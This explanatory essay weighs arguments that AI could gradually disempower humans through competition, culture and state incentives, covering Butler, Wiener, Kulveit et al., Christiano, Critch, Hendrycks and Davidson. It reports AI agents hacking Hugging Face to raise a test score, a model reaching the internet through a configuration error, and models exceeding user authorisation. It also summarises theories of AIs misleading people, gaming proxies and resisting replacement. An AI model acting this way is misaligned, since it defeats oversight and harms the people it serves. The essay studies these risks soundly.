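# Could unregulated AI take over creative and decision-making judgement and make people obsolete?

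## What the argument claims and where it came from

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), human obsolescence means that a society no longer needs people to do the work and make the decisions that run it. The worry predates computers, and for most of its history it was about physical and routine work. Machines took over tasks such as lifting, weaving and calculating, but people still decided what the machines should do. With AI, the worry has shifted to those decisions. *Preparing for AI labour shocks should be a resilience priority for Europe*, a 2025 article from the European think tank CFG, describes AI as a challenge to cognitive, creative and decision-making roles that people long considered safe.

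Creative judgement means choosing what is worth making or pursuing, rather than producing many candidates. Software that drafts four hundred manuscripts may not exercise it, but an editor who picks one of them does. Decision-making judgement means choosing an action under uncertainty, including deciding how much each outcome matters. A surgeon who advises against an operation has estimated the odds and weighed some extra months of life against pain.

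Some researchers and writers argue that unregulated AI systems capable of both creative and decision-making judgement will displace people until humans have little say over firms, states and culture. This is usually called gradual disempowerment, meaning that people lose influence as AI replaces them in many small steps, without a revolt or sudden seizure of power. Others answer that people will stay in charge because AI will act for them, or that institutions will adopt it slowly and keep control.

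### Three degrees of obsolescence

The word "obsolete" can describe a worker, a profession or nearly everyone, and each use calls for its own evidence.

The mildest degree of obsolescence is losing a job. For example, a translator's agency switches to software and stops calling her. She may find other work, and other translators may keep their jobs. We can't conclude anything from her case about who governs the country.

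At the next degree, the members of a profession may keep their salaries and titles but no longer make the decisions. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?*, a book review from September 2026, opens with a software engineer whose colleagues respond to hard problems by asking why they don't just give them to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Claude produces an impressive solution within minutes. The engineer still has his job and does not mind the help, but he minds that his colleagues have stopped treating him as an authority. This is one anecdote, from a friend of the reviewer, but it shows that a person can lose authority without losing pay.

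In the most extreme case, voters, owners and managers can object, but people in general have no effective say in what firms and states do. *Human Empowerment in an AI Society* distinguishes several routes to disempowerment. A few people can concentrate power and leave almost everyone else without it. Every actor can lose at once, like nations stuck in an arms race that none of them wanted. Or human culture and ideas can stop shaping the future. If power concentrates, some people are still in charge, so a remedy aimed at runaway machines would not address the problem.

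Writers often treat job losses as evidence that people are losing their say in decisions, but the inference is weak. Companies could hire fewer junior programmers while parliaments, courts and company boards decide as much as before. A country could also have full employment even if its people took their instructions from machines.

### What "without regulation" covers

The phrase conflates delegation with unregulated deployment. Delegation means letting an AI system's choice take effect without a person approving it first. Unregulated deployment means using AI where no binding outside rule limits which decisions it may make or requires a person to be accountable for them.

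A lack of regulation and the delegation of judgement to AI can each occur without the other. A bank under no legal duty may still have an officer sign off every loan, because bad loans cost it money. A legislature may let software refuse loans on its own but make the bank pay for wrongful refusals. The case is harder to classify when the law requires an officer's signature and the officer signs in four seconds without reading the file. Formally, the bank has delegated nothing, but the software has in effect made the decision. Such a law requires human review, in which a person checks, approves or overrules an AI system's choice, and whether it achieves anything depends on how much checking the person actually does.

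### Agents and alignment

Delegation matters more as AI systems act as well as answer questions. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to take a series of actions towards a goal, with little step-by-step instruction. If a manager asks an agent to find a cheaper supplier, it may search the market, write to six firms, compare their quotes and place an order. The manager approved the goal, but the agent made the smaller choices, including which firms to ignore, and acted on them without her approval.

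The heads of AI companies expect AI to do far more than purchasing. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and able to write extremely good novels, direct experiments and order materials. He also lists "taking or giving directions to humans", so the AI could instruct people as well as follow their instructions. He is describing a threshold, not the measured abilities of a product.

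Redwood Research argues in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) that AI agents can often complete very large software engineering (SWE) tasks when the results are easy to check. The journalist Garrison Lovely goes further in *“Sam Altman Would Hate It.” My Book Obsolete is Available for Preorder* (2026), crediting AI with doing "year-long engineering projects in an hour", presumably meaning projects that would take people a year. Redwood's qualifier, "easy-to-verify", matters at least as much as the length of the tasks. A program either passes its tests or fails them, but there is no comparable test for a choice of market or prison sentence, so how reliably agents handle such choices is a separate question.

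Alignment is the degree to which an AI system or an institution does what people want. The definition includes institutions because they can be badly aligned even without AI. For example, if a company poisons a river against the wishes of everyone who lives along it, an AI agent that faithfully serves the company does not help those residents.

### The six premises

The argument for obsolescence needs six premises.

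1. AI can make the judgements, well enough that an organisation would sooner have the system's choice than a person's.
2. Organisations gain by letting it. The savings in time and wages exceed the cost of mistakes, lawsuits and lost customers.
3. Competition spreads the practice, even to organisations that would prefer to keep people in the decision.
4. Human review does not preserve control. Reviewers may lack the time or the knowledge to overrule the system, and they are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows it to be wrong.
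5. No rule prevents it, whether because no government makes one or because nobody enforces it.
6. People who are not needed lose income and influence.

Job losses require little more than the first two premises and the absence of a rule. For a profession to stop deciding, human review must fail as well. Only the claim about people in general needs all six, and a chain of that length is fragile. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each premise has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it. The chance that all six hold is then 0.8 to the sixth power, about 26%. At 95% each it is about 74%. Modest disagreements about single premises can therefore produce large disagreements about the conclusion. (People could also lose their say by some other route, so these figures are not the total risk.)

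The premise about competition may hold even where the one about ability is shaky, because if speed wins, machines could replace people without having good judgement. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that militaries do not necessarily want to take people out of decisions, but the pressure of warfare pushes them to. Rodriguez cites Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, who worried about rivals whose machines decide badly but faster.

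The sixth premise links the loss of work to the loss of power. It holds partly that if AI does the work, the labour share will shrink. This is the part of national income paid for work rather than to owners of capital, and most people live on it. The premise also concerns incentives. *The Intelligence Curse* argues that once AI removes the economic need for regular people, states and companies no longer have a reason to care about them. The computer scientist David Duvenaud told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because they needed them. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. Citizens with nothing to contribute could still campaign for a larger share of what AI produces, but Duvenaud argued that a government that restricted their civil liberties might then outcompete one that did not.

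Pensioners are an obvious counterexample, since they have considerable political influence without having jobs. Duvenaud could reply that they have that influence in states that still depend on workers, and that nobody has yet seen a state that depends on neither workers nor pensioners.

Those who expect competition to displace people accept all six premises, though many of them think governments could still change the fifth. Those who expect AI to work for people can accept the first three. They deny the sixth, at least as it applies to influence, and they think the failure of human review does little harm if every person has a capable and loyal AI representative. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* questions that remedy with two cases. In the first, small states in an arms race each send an AI diplomat, and the cleverer diplomats may only find more exotic ways to block a settlement.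 In the second, monkeys living in a valuable forest beside a human city have human advocates, some monkeys more than others, but humans make all the decisions that matter. Loyal representation may not be enough for clients who cannot follow the negotiation. The monkey analogy assumes that the gap in understanding between people and AI is as wide as the one between monkeys and people, which defenders of the remedy need not accept.

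People who treat AI as a normal technology and expect slow adoption dispute the middle steps of the argument. They deny that organisations gain by handing over decisions where mistakes have serious consequences, or that competition forces them to do so quickly. They also think that people can keep control of the systems they use, and that existing rules already limit what firms may delegate in many cases.

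### From Butler to Lovely

*Darwin Among the Machines*, the oldest text in this line, is a letter from the English writer Samuel Butler to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, in June 1863. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life and suggested that their usefulness to people determines which designs survive, as natural selection does for animals. By adding self-regulating and self-acting power year after year, people were "creating our own successors". Humans would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, well fed and kindly treated but without any say. Yet Butler's machines cannot breed or repair themselves, so they need people to do both, and more and more people spend their lives tending them. People therefore lose power but stay fully employed, which is nearly the reverse of the modern sixth premise. It is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant this.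 He recommended destroying every machine at once, and added that if this was impossible, the servitude had already begun.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, disputed the belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. He cited existing game-playing programs as evidence. The simplest gave fixed weights to factors such as pieces won and freedom of movement, and played whichever move scored highest. Newer ones also paused to review past games and adjusted the weights to fit the games that ended in wins. After 10 to 20 hours of this, a checkers program could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener called this originality, in the weighting of strategy as well as in tactics, but it was limited because people had still supplied the list of factors and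 the goal of winning.

Wiener's argument about control has aged better than his examples. He argued that a machine may work faster than people can understand what it is doing, so although they can in theory always criticise it, their criticism may come long after it is useful. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner is bankrupted by unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concluded that people who use machines they cannot interrupt in time had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire", which is essentially what is now called the alignment problem. He also doubted that a servant could be both perfectly loyal and perfectly intelligent, and recalled the clever Greek slave who ended up directing his Roman master. He expected the human brain to stay ahead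 of machines at some level for a long time, though that level would keep rising.

Bill Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) brought the idea of drift to a wide readership. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wrote its passage on drift, which Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, found quoted in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Joy called Kaczynski's bombings murderous but saw "some merit in the reasoning". In the passage, people let machines make more of the decisions because the results are better, until the decisions that keep society running are too complex for people to make intelligently. People neither hand over power on purpose nor have it taken from them, but by then switching the machines off would amount to suicide. Kaczynski also described an outcome in which a tiny elite keeps control and has no use for anyone else.

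Joy also quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who came closest to making the outcome depend on regulation. Moravec wrote that in a "completely free marketplace", robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until humans could not afford to live. He thought governments could delay this by taxing robot labour to support people in style, perhaps for a long while. Joy himself worried mostly about robots, engineered organisms and tiny machines that copy themselves. When Joy described his fears to the computer designer Danny Hillis, Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Joy took this for serenity, but it also fairly describes how the loss would happen on the drift account.

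The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra calls the end state the "obsolescence regime". In *What we're doing here*, the opening piece of her series *Planned Obsolescence*, she describes the aim as thinking ahead to a possible future in which AI is "making all the most important decisions". This description leaves open how many people still have jobs. Some people expect very capable AI without expecting fewer jobs. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI risk, Cotra recalled a panel whose members seemed to expect, within five years, AI that could do everything the best human experts do. Eight of the ten also thought that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next decade. When she pressed some of them afterwards, they fell back on a much weaker idea of what such AI would be, and their optimism about jobs depended on that weaker idea.

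Lovely's *Obsolete* (2026) adds intent to the argument. Butler and Kaczynski described people becoming dependent without meaning to, whereas Lovely describes an "Obsoleting Project", in which a small group with enormous funding sets out to build a machine that produces labour itself. His main evidence is AI companies' own statements. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence, its stated goal, as a highly autonomous system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This is good evidence of an ambition, but it doesn't show that the ambition will succeed or that it amounts to a plan to remove people from decisions. Lovely acknowledges that the companies' leaders may contest his framing by saying that AI will augment workers or create new jobs.

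Lovely is more original on alignment, which he divides into four layers. The first two are getting machines to do what their makers want and having makers who want the right things. The third is economic, because "unregulated competitors" will do only as much alignment as helps them compete. The fourth is geopolitical, because fear of foreign rivals drives a race that lowers everyone's standards. If he is right, a technical solution would not change the premises about competition and rules. His own remedy is to stop the project altogether. Lovely, who studied how the Nuclear Freeze movement helped turn Ronald Reagan towards arms control, calls stopping "ambitious, but eminently achievable", whereas Butler treated the impossibility of stopping as proof of defeat.

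## The case that competition removes people from decisions

Lovely attributes human obsolescence to a small group that is trying to bring it about, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that it could happen without anyone intending it. Their paper, co-written with Duvenaud, is the most systematic version of the argument that competition will push people out of decisions. The argument doesn't assume a sudden jump in what AI can do, only that firms, governments and audiences keep choosing whatever serves them best. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) condensed it in *Position* for the International Conference on Machine Learning, in a category for papers that defend a view and need not report experiments, so they support it with history, economics and analogy.

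The argument consists of six claims. Large systems such as markets and governments currently give people roughly what they want, although nothing guarantees this. People keep the systems that way partly on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought. If the systems need less of that work and thought, both kinds of influence shrink. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI will pursue the reward more effectively than people did. A system that starts to serve people less well can make others do the same, as when a rich company obtains favourable laws. If all the systems serve people less and less well, people could lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, and eventually perhaps to feed themselves.

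The case depends mostly on the influence that people have without trying, which is also the hardest part to test. Kulveit and colleagues concede that its importance is difficult to recognise "because we have never seen its absence". Even the worst governments in history needed people to farm, fight and keep records, which gave those people some influence over them and helped to bring down governments that could not meet basic needs. There is no record of a state or an economy without that need, so the case has to be made one system at a time, by working out what makes each one respond to human wishes and whether AI would remove it.

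### The economy

The main tie in the economy is wages. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces, and Kulveit and colleagues put the labour share at around 60% for over a century. People mostly buy what other people make, with money they earned from their own work. A customer can get a coffee because farmers, agricultural scientists, lorry drivers and baristas each found it worth their while to help supply it, though none of them was trying to align the economy with anybody's wishes.

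If AI does the work and a smaller share of income goes to workers, their wishes will have less influence on what the economy produces. AI could also take over decisions about where money goes, such as whom to hire, what to invest in and which supplier to use. According to the paper, this would be a break with earlier automation. A calculator does the arithmetic, but a person still decides which sums are worth doing. AI systems can increasingly do both, so workers can't count on moving from calculation to work that requires judgement.

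People's deliberate influence would weaken as well. Workers can strike, customers can boycott, and a company with a bad enough reputation has trouble hiring good chemists, a problem it would not have if it used AI chemists.

Kulveit and colleagues name four incentives that would lead firms down this path:

- **Competitive pressure.** They expect AI systems to make better and faster decisions about investment, supply chains and the use of resources. A firm that insists on strict human oversight would then be at a significant disadvantage.
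- **Scalability.** A human expert takes years to train and nobody can copy her. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, run it all night and update it everywhere at once, which makes firms built on AI more attractive to investors.
- **Governance gaps.** Hiring a person brings minimum wages, safety standards, social security contributions and income tax. AI systems carry few equivalent costs, and regulators may adapt more slowly than the technology.
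- **Disinvestment in human skill.** Once a task looks likely to be automatable, firms have less reason to train people for it and people have less reason to learn it. The supply of skilled people shrinks before AI can do the whole job, which makes AI more necessary.

Scalability, governance gaps and disinvestment explain why a firm would use AI, but the firm could still have a person approve the AI's choices. Only competitive pressure explains why it would drop that approval, which requires approval to put the firm at a disadvantage, either because it is slow or because the person often wrongly overrules the system. Disinvestment makes that change harder to reverse. A bank that has trained no loan officers for fifteen years, for example, cannot easily go back to using them.

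The paper distinguishes two outcomes. In *relative* disempowerment, people may be richer than ever, living on investments or state payments, while their share of economic influence falls towards zero. Growth is high, but more and more of it consists of building computing infrastructure for purposes no person chose. In *absolute* disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy, either because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, much as Moravec predicted, or because suppliers of ordinary human goods close when their remaining customers are too poor to be worth serving. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in that economy to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence.

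People could lose their wages without losing their influence over the economy, because companies have owners, and today those owners are ultimately people. The economy would turn towards AI operations that no human wants only if owners stopped meaningfully directing their companies or AI systems came to control property themselves. The paper mentions that some AI systems might "effectively own themselves", but says little about how the law would come to allow this. Defenders of the opposing view rely on ownership for this reason.

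### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues borrow an evolutionary model of culture in which ideas, practices and beliefs compete to spread. Some spread because they help the people who adopt them, as recipes and currencies do, and others because they exploit human weaknesses. All of them have needed people to spread them, which has put a rough limit on the damage, since a belief that ruins a community tends to disappear with it. AI could create, select and pass on ideas itself, which could allow a destructive idea to outlast the people who believed it.

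People would have ordinary reasons to let this happen. An AI companion can offer more patience and affection than most friends can, and AI-made songs and stories are cheap and can suit each person's taste, even when the best human work is better. Once enough conversation takes place through AI, people who don't use it are at a disadvantage, roughly like someone who goes to court without a lawyer. Societies slowly learned to resist spam and online radicalisation, but AI might produce new bad influences faster than people can learn to resist them.

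*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026), a workshop paper, extends the cultural part of the argument. Its closest thing to a real case is Sydney, a moody and sometimes manipulative personality that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies, including Meta's Llama 3.1, then fell into similar behaviour after a few lines of prompting. The paper describes Sydney as a strain spread by the AI training loop rather than by humans. That goes too far, because the paper also says that users deliberately drew the personality out and journalists publicised it. Sydney shows that a cultural pattern can persist because machines reproduce it easily, but not that one can persist without human interest.

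Under relative disempowerment, human art could flourish while having little effect on where culture goes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists use modern tools to produce more elaborate traditional work than before, but whose cultures are marginal in the states where they live. Under absolute disempowerment, most culture would pass between AI systems, too fast and in forms too complex for people to follow. The culture that did reach people would treat them as a resource, by holding their attention or recruiting them into ideological fights they barely understand.

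Sahoo thinks culture is the most dangerous of the three systems because its loss is hard to notice. People notice when they can't find work or when their votes stop mattering, but culture shapes what they want. If AI gradually changes their preferences, they will think they have simply changed their minds. This is also a problem for *Gradual Disempowerment*, which defines alignment by what humans want. That standard works reasonably well for consumer goods like coffee, but badly for a system that produces the wants. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge this when they note that many past societies would have found modern Western individualism incomprehensible.

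The self-concealment claim could also apply to ordinary cultural change. Cities, printing and television changed what people wanted, and most people who live with the results don't think of themselves as captured. Sahoo needs a way to tell the two apart, and his proposed index provides part of it. The index would measure, among other things, the share of widely consumed works made mainly by people and the share of decisions about distributing them made by people. An outsider could measure both without asking audiences whether they felt free. These measures would show who was choosing, but not whether the choices were worse.

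### The state and the comparison with oil

The paper gives a more detailed version of Duvenaud's claim that governments treat citizens well because they need them. States have needed people to pay taxes, serve in armies and staff offices. A state that wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan as autocracies where investment in education helped bring about democracy within two generations. They argue that the state's dependence on its citizens may matter more than elections, which are the visible mechanism of control.

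AI could remove a government's dependence on its people in three areas. If AI produces most of the wealth, tax revenue no longer rises with the education and productivity of the population. If AI runs surveillance and weapons, a government no longer has to worry that its soldiers will refuse to fire on their neighbours, and it may be able to stop protests before they form. And if AI drafts, interprets and applies the law, fewer officials can use discretion when a rule produces a cruel result.

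Governments have their own reasons to hand decisions to AI. They fear falling behind other states, they want cheaper and faster administration, and many would like officials who never take bribes or build a rival power base. The early results might be popular, with less crime and better public services. Politicians would still hold office, but they would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law says. At the extreme, citizens would live under rules they couldn't understand without AI help, and the government would treat human involvement as a security risk.

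The best available evidence for all this comes from *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue more than on taxes. A government with oil doesn't need much tax, so citizens have less cause to demand a say in how it spends. It can use the money to keep the loyalty of the people who could overthrow it, mainly the army and social elites. It can also neglect the general population with less harm to itself, because its revenue doesn't come from them. The same reasoning applies if the revenue comes from the profits of AI companies instead of oil.

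This comparison is persuasive, but it supports a weaker claim than the paper's. Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and remains a democracy, probably in part because it had strong democratic institutions and taxed its people before the oil arrived. That suggests the order of events matters, so the comparison may overstate the danger to established democracies. It may also understate how bad the extreme case could get, because even the worst oil states still need human soldiers, police and clerks, and AI might remove that need.

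### Why drift in one system weakens the others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies, governments and the public can influence one another in harmful ways as effectively as they can check one another. Governments can regulate companies that stop serving people, and voters and the press can object if governments stop serving them. But companies can also use their money to shape public policy and public attitudes, as the tobacco industry did for decades. A company that gains by replacing people with AI has a reason to lobby for laws that permit it and to run advertising that makes it seem normal, and each replacement gives the company more money to do so.

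Using a healthy system to repair a failing one can also overload the healthy one. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government responds by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income. People can eat, but they now depend for their income on a government that no longer depends on their taxes, so economic leverage has shifted from them to the state. Their security then depends on politics alone, at a time when the state has its own reasons to need them less.

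The drift would also be correlated across systems, because the same incentive to use a cheaper and faster substitute applies in all of them at once. Sahoo argues that culture shifts first, then politics, then the regulation of the economy, which speeds up the adoption of AI. The original paper makes the more cautious claim that the process could begin in any system. Sahoo bases his ordering mainly on the effects of social media on politics, which are weak evidence for which system changes first.

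None of this yet makes the loss permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, divide the process into three steps, in which authority passes to AI, people become less able to act, and realistic ways to restore that ability disappear. They insist that each step needs its own evidence. People who delegate decisions may keep the legal right to decide, an alternative supplier, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The requirement is fair, and *Gradual Disempowerment* meets it only in part. It gives plausible reasons why people might lose each way of regaining control, such as lost skills, weak protest and dependence on state payments, but it doesn't show that they would lose them all before they noticed and reacted.

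### What Christiano, Critch and Hendrycks add

Kulveit and colleagues drew on a decade of similar arguments, and three of them supply mechanisms that their paper treats briefly.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, published the essay *What failure looks like* in 2019. Its first half concerns measurement. Machine learning is good at improving whatever people can measure, and much of what they care about is hard to measure. A police force can train a system to reduce reported crime, but fewer reports may mean that victims have given up on the police. An investment system can increase a client's wealth on paper without increasing what she actually controls. As AI becomes more capable, the gap between the measure and the aim widens, while the figures people use to check on it continue to look good. Human reasoning has a harder and harder time competing with systems that are pursuing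 easily measured goals. This explains how people could approve every step and still lose control, which competition alone does not explain. (The second half of the essay concerns AI systems that learn to seek influence for its own sake, and ends in a more sudden breakdown.)

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, described a "production web" in a 2021 essay on failures involving many AI systems. In his story, companies gradually automate their management, and the more fully automated ones do business faster, particularly with each other. They form a network that produces materials, machines and services largely for its own members. Their human board members struggle to tell whether the companies are still serving anyone, and regulators can't keep up. Eventually the network uses up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland and drinking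 water. Critch's main point is that the process doesn't depend on any particular company. If one withdraws, another takes over its role, so finding and fixing a single badly aligned system would change little.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applies natural selection to AI systems themselves rather than to companies. Selection needs only variation, a way to pass on traits, and some traits that lead to more copies than others. AI systems meet these conditions because they come in many versions, developers build new ones from old ones, and customers keep those that perform best. Hendrycks expects selection to favour systems that take over human roles, mislead people when doing so helps them, and resist replacement.

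His conclusion depends heavily on who selects the AI systems. Farmers bred dogs and cattle for docility, and companies that buy AI systems have good reason to prefer obedient ones. Selection would favour the traits Hendrycks fears only where buyers can't detect or don't mind them. Christiano's point about measurement gives one reason to think buyers often can't detect them.

### How large the advantage would have to be

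In all these accounts, the firm with fewer people in its decisions wins, but how fast it wins matters a great deal. Kulveit and colleagues call the disadvantage of keeping human oversight "significant" without putting a number on it. Some invented figures show why the number matters.

If firms that let AI act without human approval start with 1% of a market and grow at 8% a year while the rest grow at 3%, the two groups will be the same size after about 97 years. The ratio between them starts at 1 to 99 and rises by a factor of 1.08/1.03 each year, so it reaches 1 after ln(99) / ln(1.08/1.03) years. If the first group grows at 30% a year instead, it takes about 20 years.

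These figures assume that no firm changes sides and that errors cause no losses beyond those already included in the growth rates. The table relaxes each assumption in turn, keeping the remaining firms' growth at 3%.

| Growth of firms without human approval | Further assumption | Years to reach half the market |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | none | 97 |
| 15% | none | 42 |
| 30% | none | 20 |
| 8% | 1 in 20 of them collapses each year after an uncaught error | never |
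| 30% | 1 in 20 of them collapses each year after an uncaught error | 25 |
| 8% | 5% of the remaining business drops human approval each year | 11 |
| 3% | 5% of the remaining business drops human approval each year | 13 |

Without imitation, a five-point advantage in growth barely matters for policy. Technology and law could change completely several times in ninety-seven years, and a modest rate of serious accidents eliminates the advantage. The same accident rate delays the effect of a large advantage by only about five years. The mechanism is therefore most plausible where AI is far faster than people and errors do little harm, as might be the case in online advertising but not in running a nuclear power station.

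Imitation matters more than growth. If 5% of the remaining business drops human approval each year, the whole process takes 11 years, or 13 if dropping approval brings no advantage. Managers would only have to believe that it did, or fear explaining to shareholders why they were the last to try it. So people could lose their place in decisions even if AI were no better at making them. But after a few expensive scandals, firms could also copy one another in restoring human approval, if they still had people able to give it.

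### The AI developers as a test

*Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that those who resist competitive pressure will eventually lose their place to those who do not. AI companies are a useful test because several have said publicly that they would hold back when safety required it, and rivals were close behind them. The test is inexact because these companies are deciding whether to train or release a model, while the paper is mostly about whether a person stays in charge of ordinary decisions, but the supposed pressure is the same in both cases.

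Events in early 2026 matched the theory's prediction. In February, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* summarised the change as a choice to race rivals rather than delay risky AI. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The physicist Max Tegmark, a prominent critic of the industry, disputes that the companies were simply victims of this pressure. He argues, according to Atlas Daily, that they had stalled regulation for years, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

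OpenAI and Anthropic did then pause some training. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that this forced the company to pause model training. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that by early September Anthropic had disclosed a several-week pause in training unreleased models, after its own systems took unauthorised actions. OpenAI paused again in September when a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. It also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not stay reliably enough within what users had authorised.

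These pauses were short. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after barring internet access and having teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The shelved model had a successor within two months. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra launched on 17 November, two days before Anthropic's stock market debut, and that OpenAI claimed it beat Anthropic's strongest Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. Stopping for a few weeks and returning with a better product is not really resisting competition, though it shows that competition leaves some room for delay.

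Anthropic went further on 30 November, postponing training of its next model by at least six weeks and moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, so it is better evidence of voluntary restraint than the summer pauses. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models, and that Amodei wrote of "costly delays".

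Investors didn't obviously punish this. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. That is weak evidence, because rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption, and some buyers may have been responding to those. The shares had also been volatile, and the company's value had fallen from $2 trillion on its first day of trading to around $1.3 trillion. A better test would be whether Anthropic loses customers or researchers to faster rivals over the next year or two.

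The US government imposed some of the restraint. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials judged its capabilities similar. The paper's January 2025 description of AI as operating in a "regulatory vacuum" no longer fits the most advanced models in the United States, although employers still pay no payroll costs for an AI system.

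The Axios headline's comparison with the prisoner's dilemma helps explain the pattern. In that game, two players would both be better off if both held back, but each does better by pressing on, whatever the other does. Fudan University gives the same reasoning in its account of one proposal for a coordinated pause, saying that a laboratory that stops alone falls behind technically and commercially and achieves little for safety. The dilemma is milder when the same few players meet repeatedly and can see what the others are doing. That roughly describes OpenAI and Anthropic but not thousands of logistics firms or advertising agencies, so restraint among the developers is weak evidence of whether ordinary firms could hold back too.

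The companies don't claim to have escaped this pressure. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November, said that the company's September pause had hurt its competitive position, and asked for shared standards so that cautious laboratories would not be at a disadvantage. It also credited competition with driving progress and helping to "prevent a concentration of power". Competition may stop any one developer from dominating while making all of them less careful, which is the combination Critch worried about.

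In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that competition can also favour restraint. He calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but believes that a company can start a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few such conversations, those companies become much more interested in the practice, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect. This is his account of his own company, and he accepts that a race to the bottom is also very real. Still, the mechanism is plausible because AI companies compete hard for a small pool of researchers, many of whom care about safety.

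It is also an example of what Kulveit and colleagues describe. The researchers influence the companies because the companies need them. AI developers are now trying to automate AI research, and if they succeed, a recruit who turns down a job for moral reasons will have much less effect on the company that offered it.

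## The case that people stay in charge because AI works for them

Once AI does a researcher's job, she can no longer influence her employer by threatening to leave, but she could still own shares in the company, vote for the politicians who regulate it, and ask her own AI system how best to use her shares and her vote. Some critics of *Gradual Disempowerment* think that people with power would keep it in these ways. They accept that AI may come to judge better than people in nearly every field, but deny that people would then lose control.

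The main statement of this view is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a post by Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought. Davidson spent a couple of days on the paper it discusses and calls his notes "very rough". Some of the paper's authors replied under the post, and the exchange is more informative than the post alone.

Davidson argues that owners of capital can have AI invest for them, so they will still have an income if wages disappear. Voters and officials can ask AI for honest advice, so they will see a loss of control coming. People who hold power have strong selfish reasons to keep it, and AI will help them do so. If they lose it for good anyway, either the AI wasn't doing what its owners wanted or a few people used it to take power from the rest. He therefore treats gradual disempowerment as a useful way of thinking about misalignment and concentrated power,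 but doubts that it is an important risk in its own right.

Davidson guesses that scenarios in which all humans lose power, even though developers have solved alignment, are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He has no model behind this guess and gives no absolute probability. If those more familiar dangers had a 30% chance, for example, his ratio would imply 3%, which is still a lot for a permanent loss of human control. One of the paper's authors objected that a risk can deserve attention without being as likely as the worst ones, and Davidson softened his wording. Duvenaud is far more pessimistic. According to Wiblin's summary of their interview, he puts the chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70–80%. That is also a personal estimate, and it is the chance of the outcome itself,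 while Davidson's ratio compares ways it could happen.

### Whether owners would stay rich

Davidson finds little in the paper about why AI systems would start owning things. If they earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they earn wages, developers can copy them so cheaply that competition should push those wages down to the cost of running them, leaving them nothing to save. If they earned more than that, governments could tax the income at over 50% and give the money to people.

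Davidson also sees no reason why competition would favour AI-owned property. An owner can let AI make every decision in her business without ever checking on it, lose no speed to her rivals, and still collect the profits. This is a good reply to the argument from competition, which gives owners a reason to hand over decisions but not ownership.

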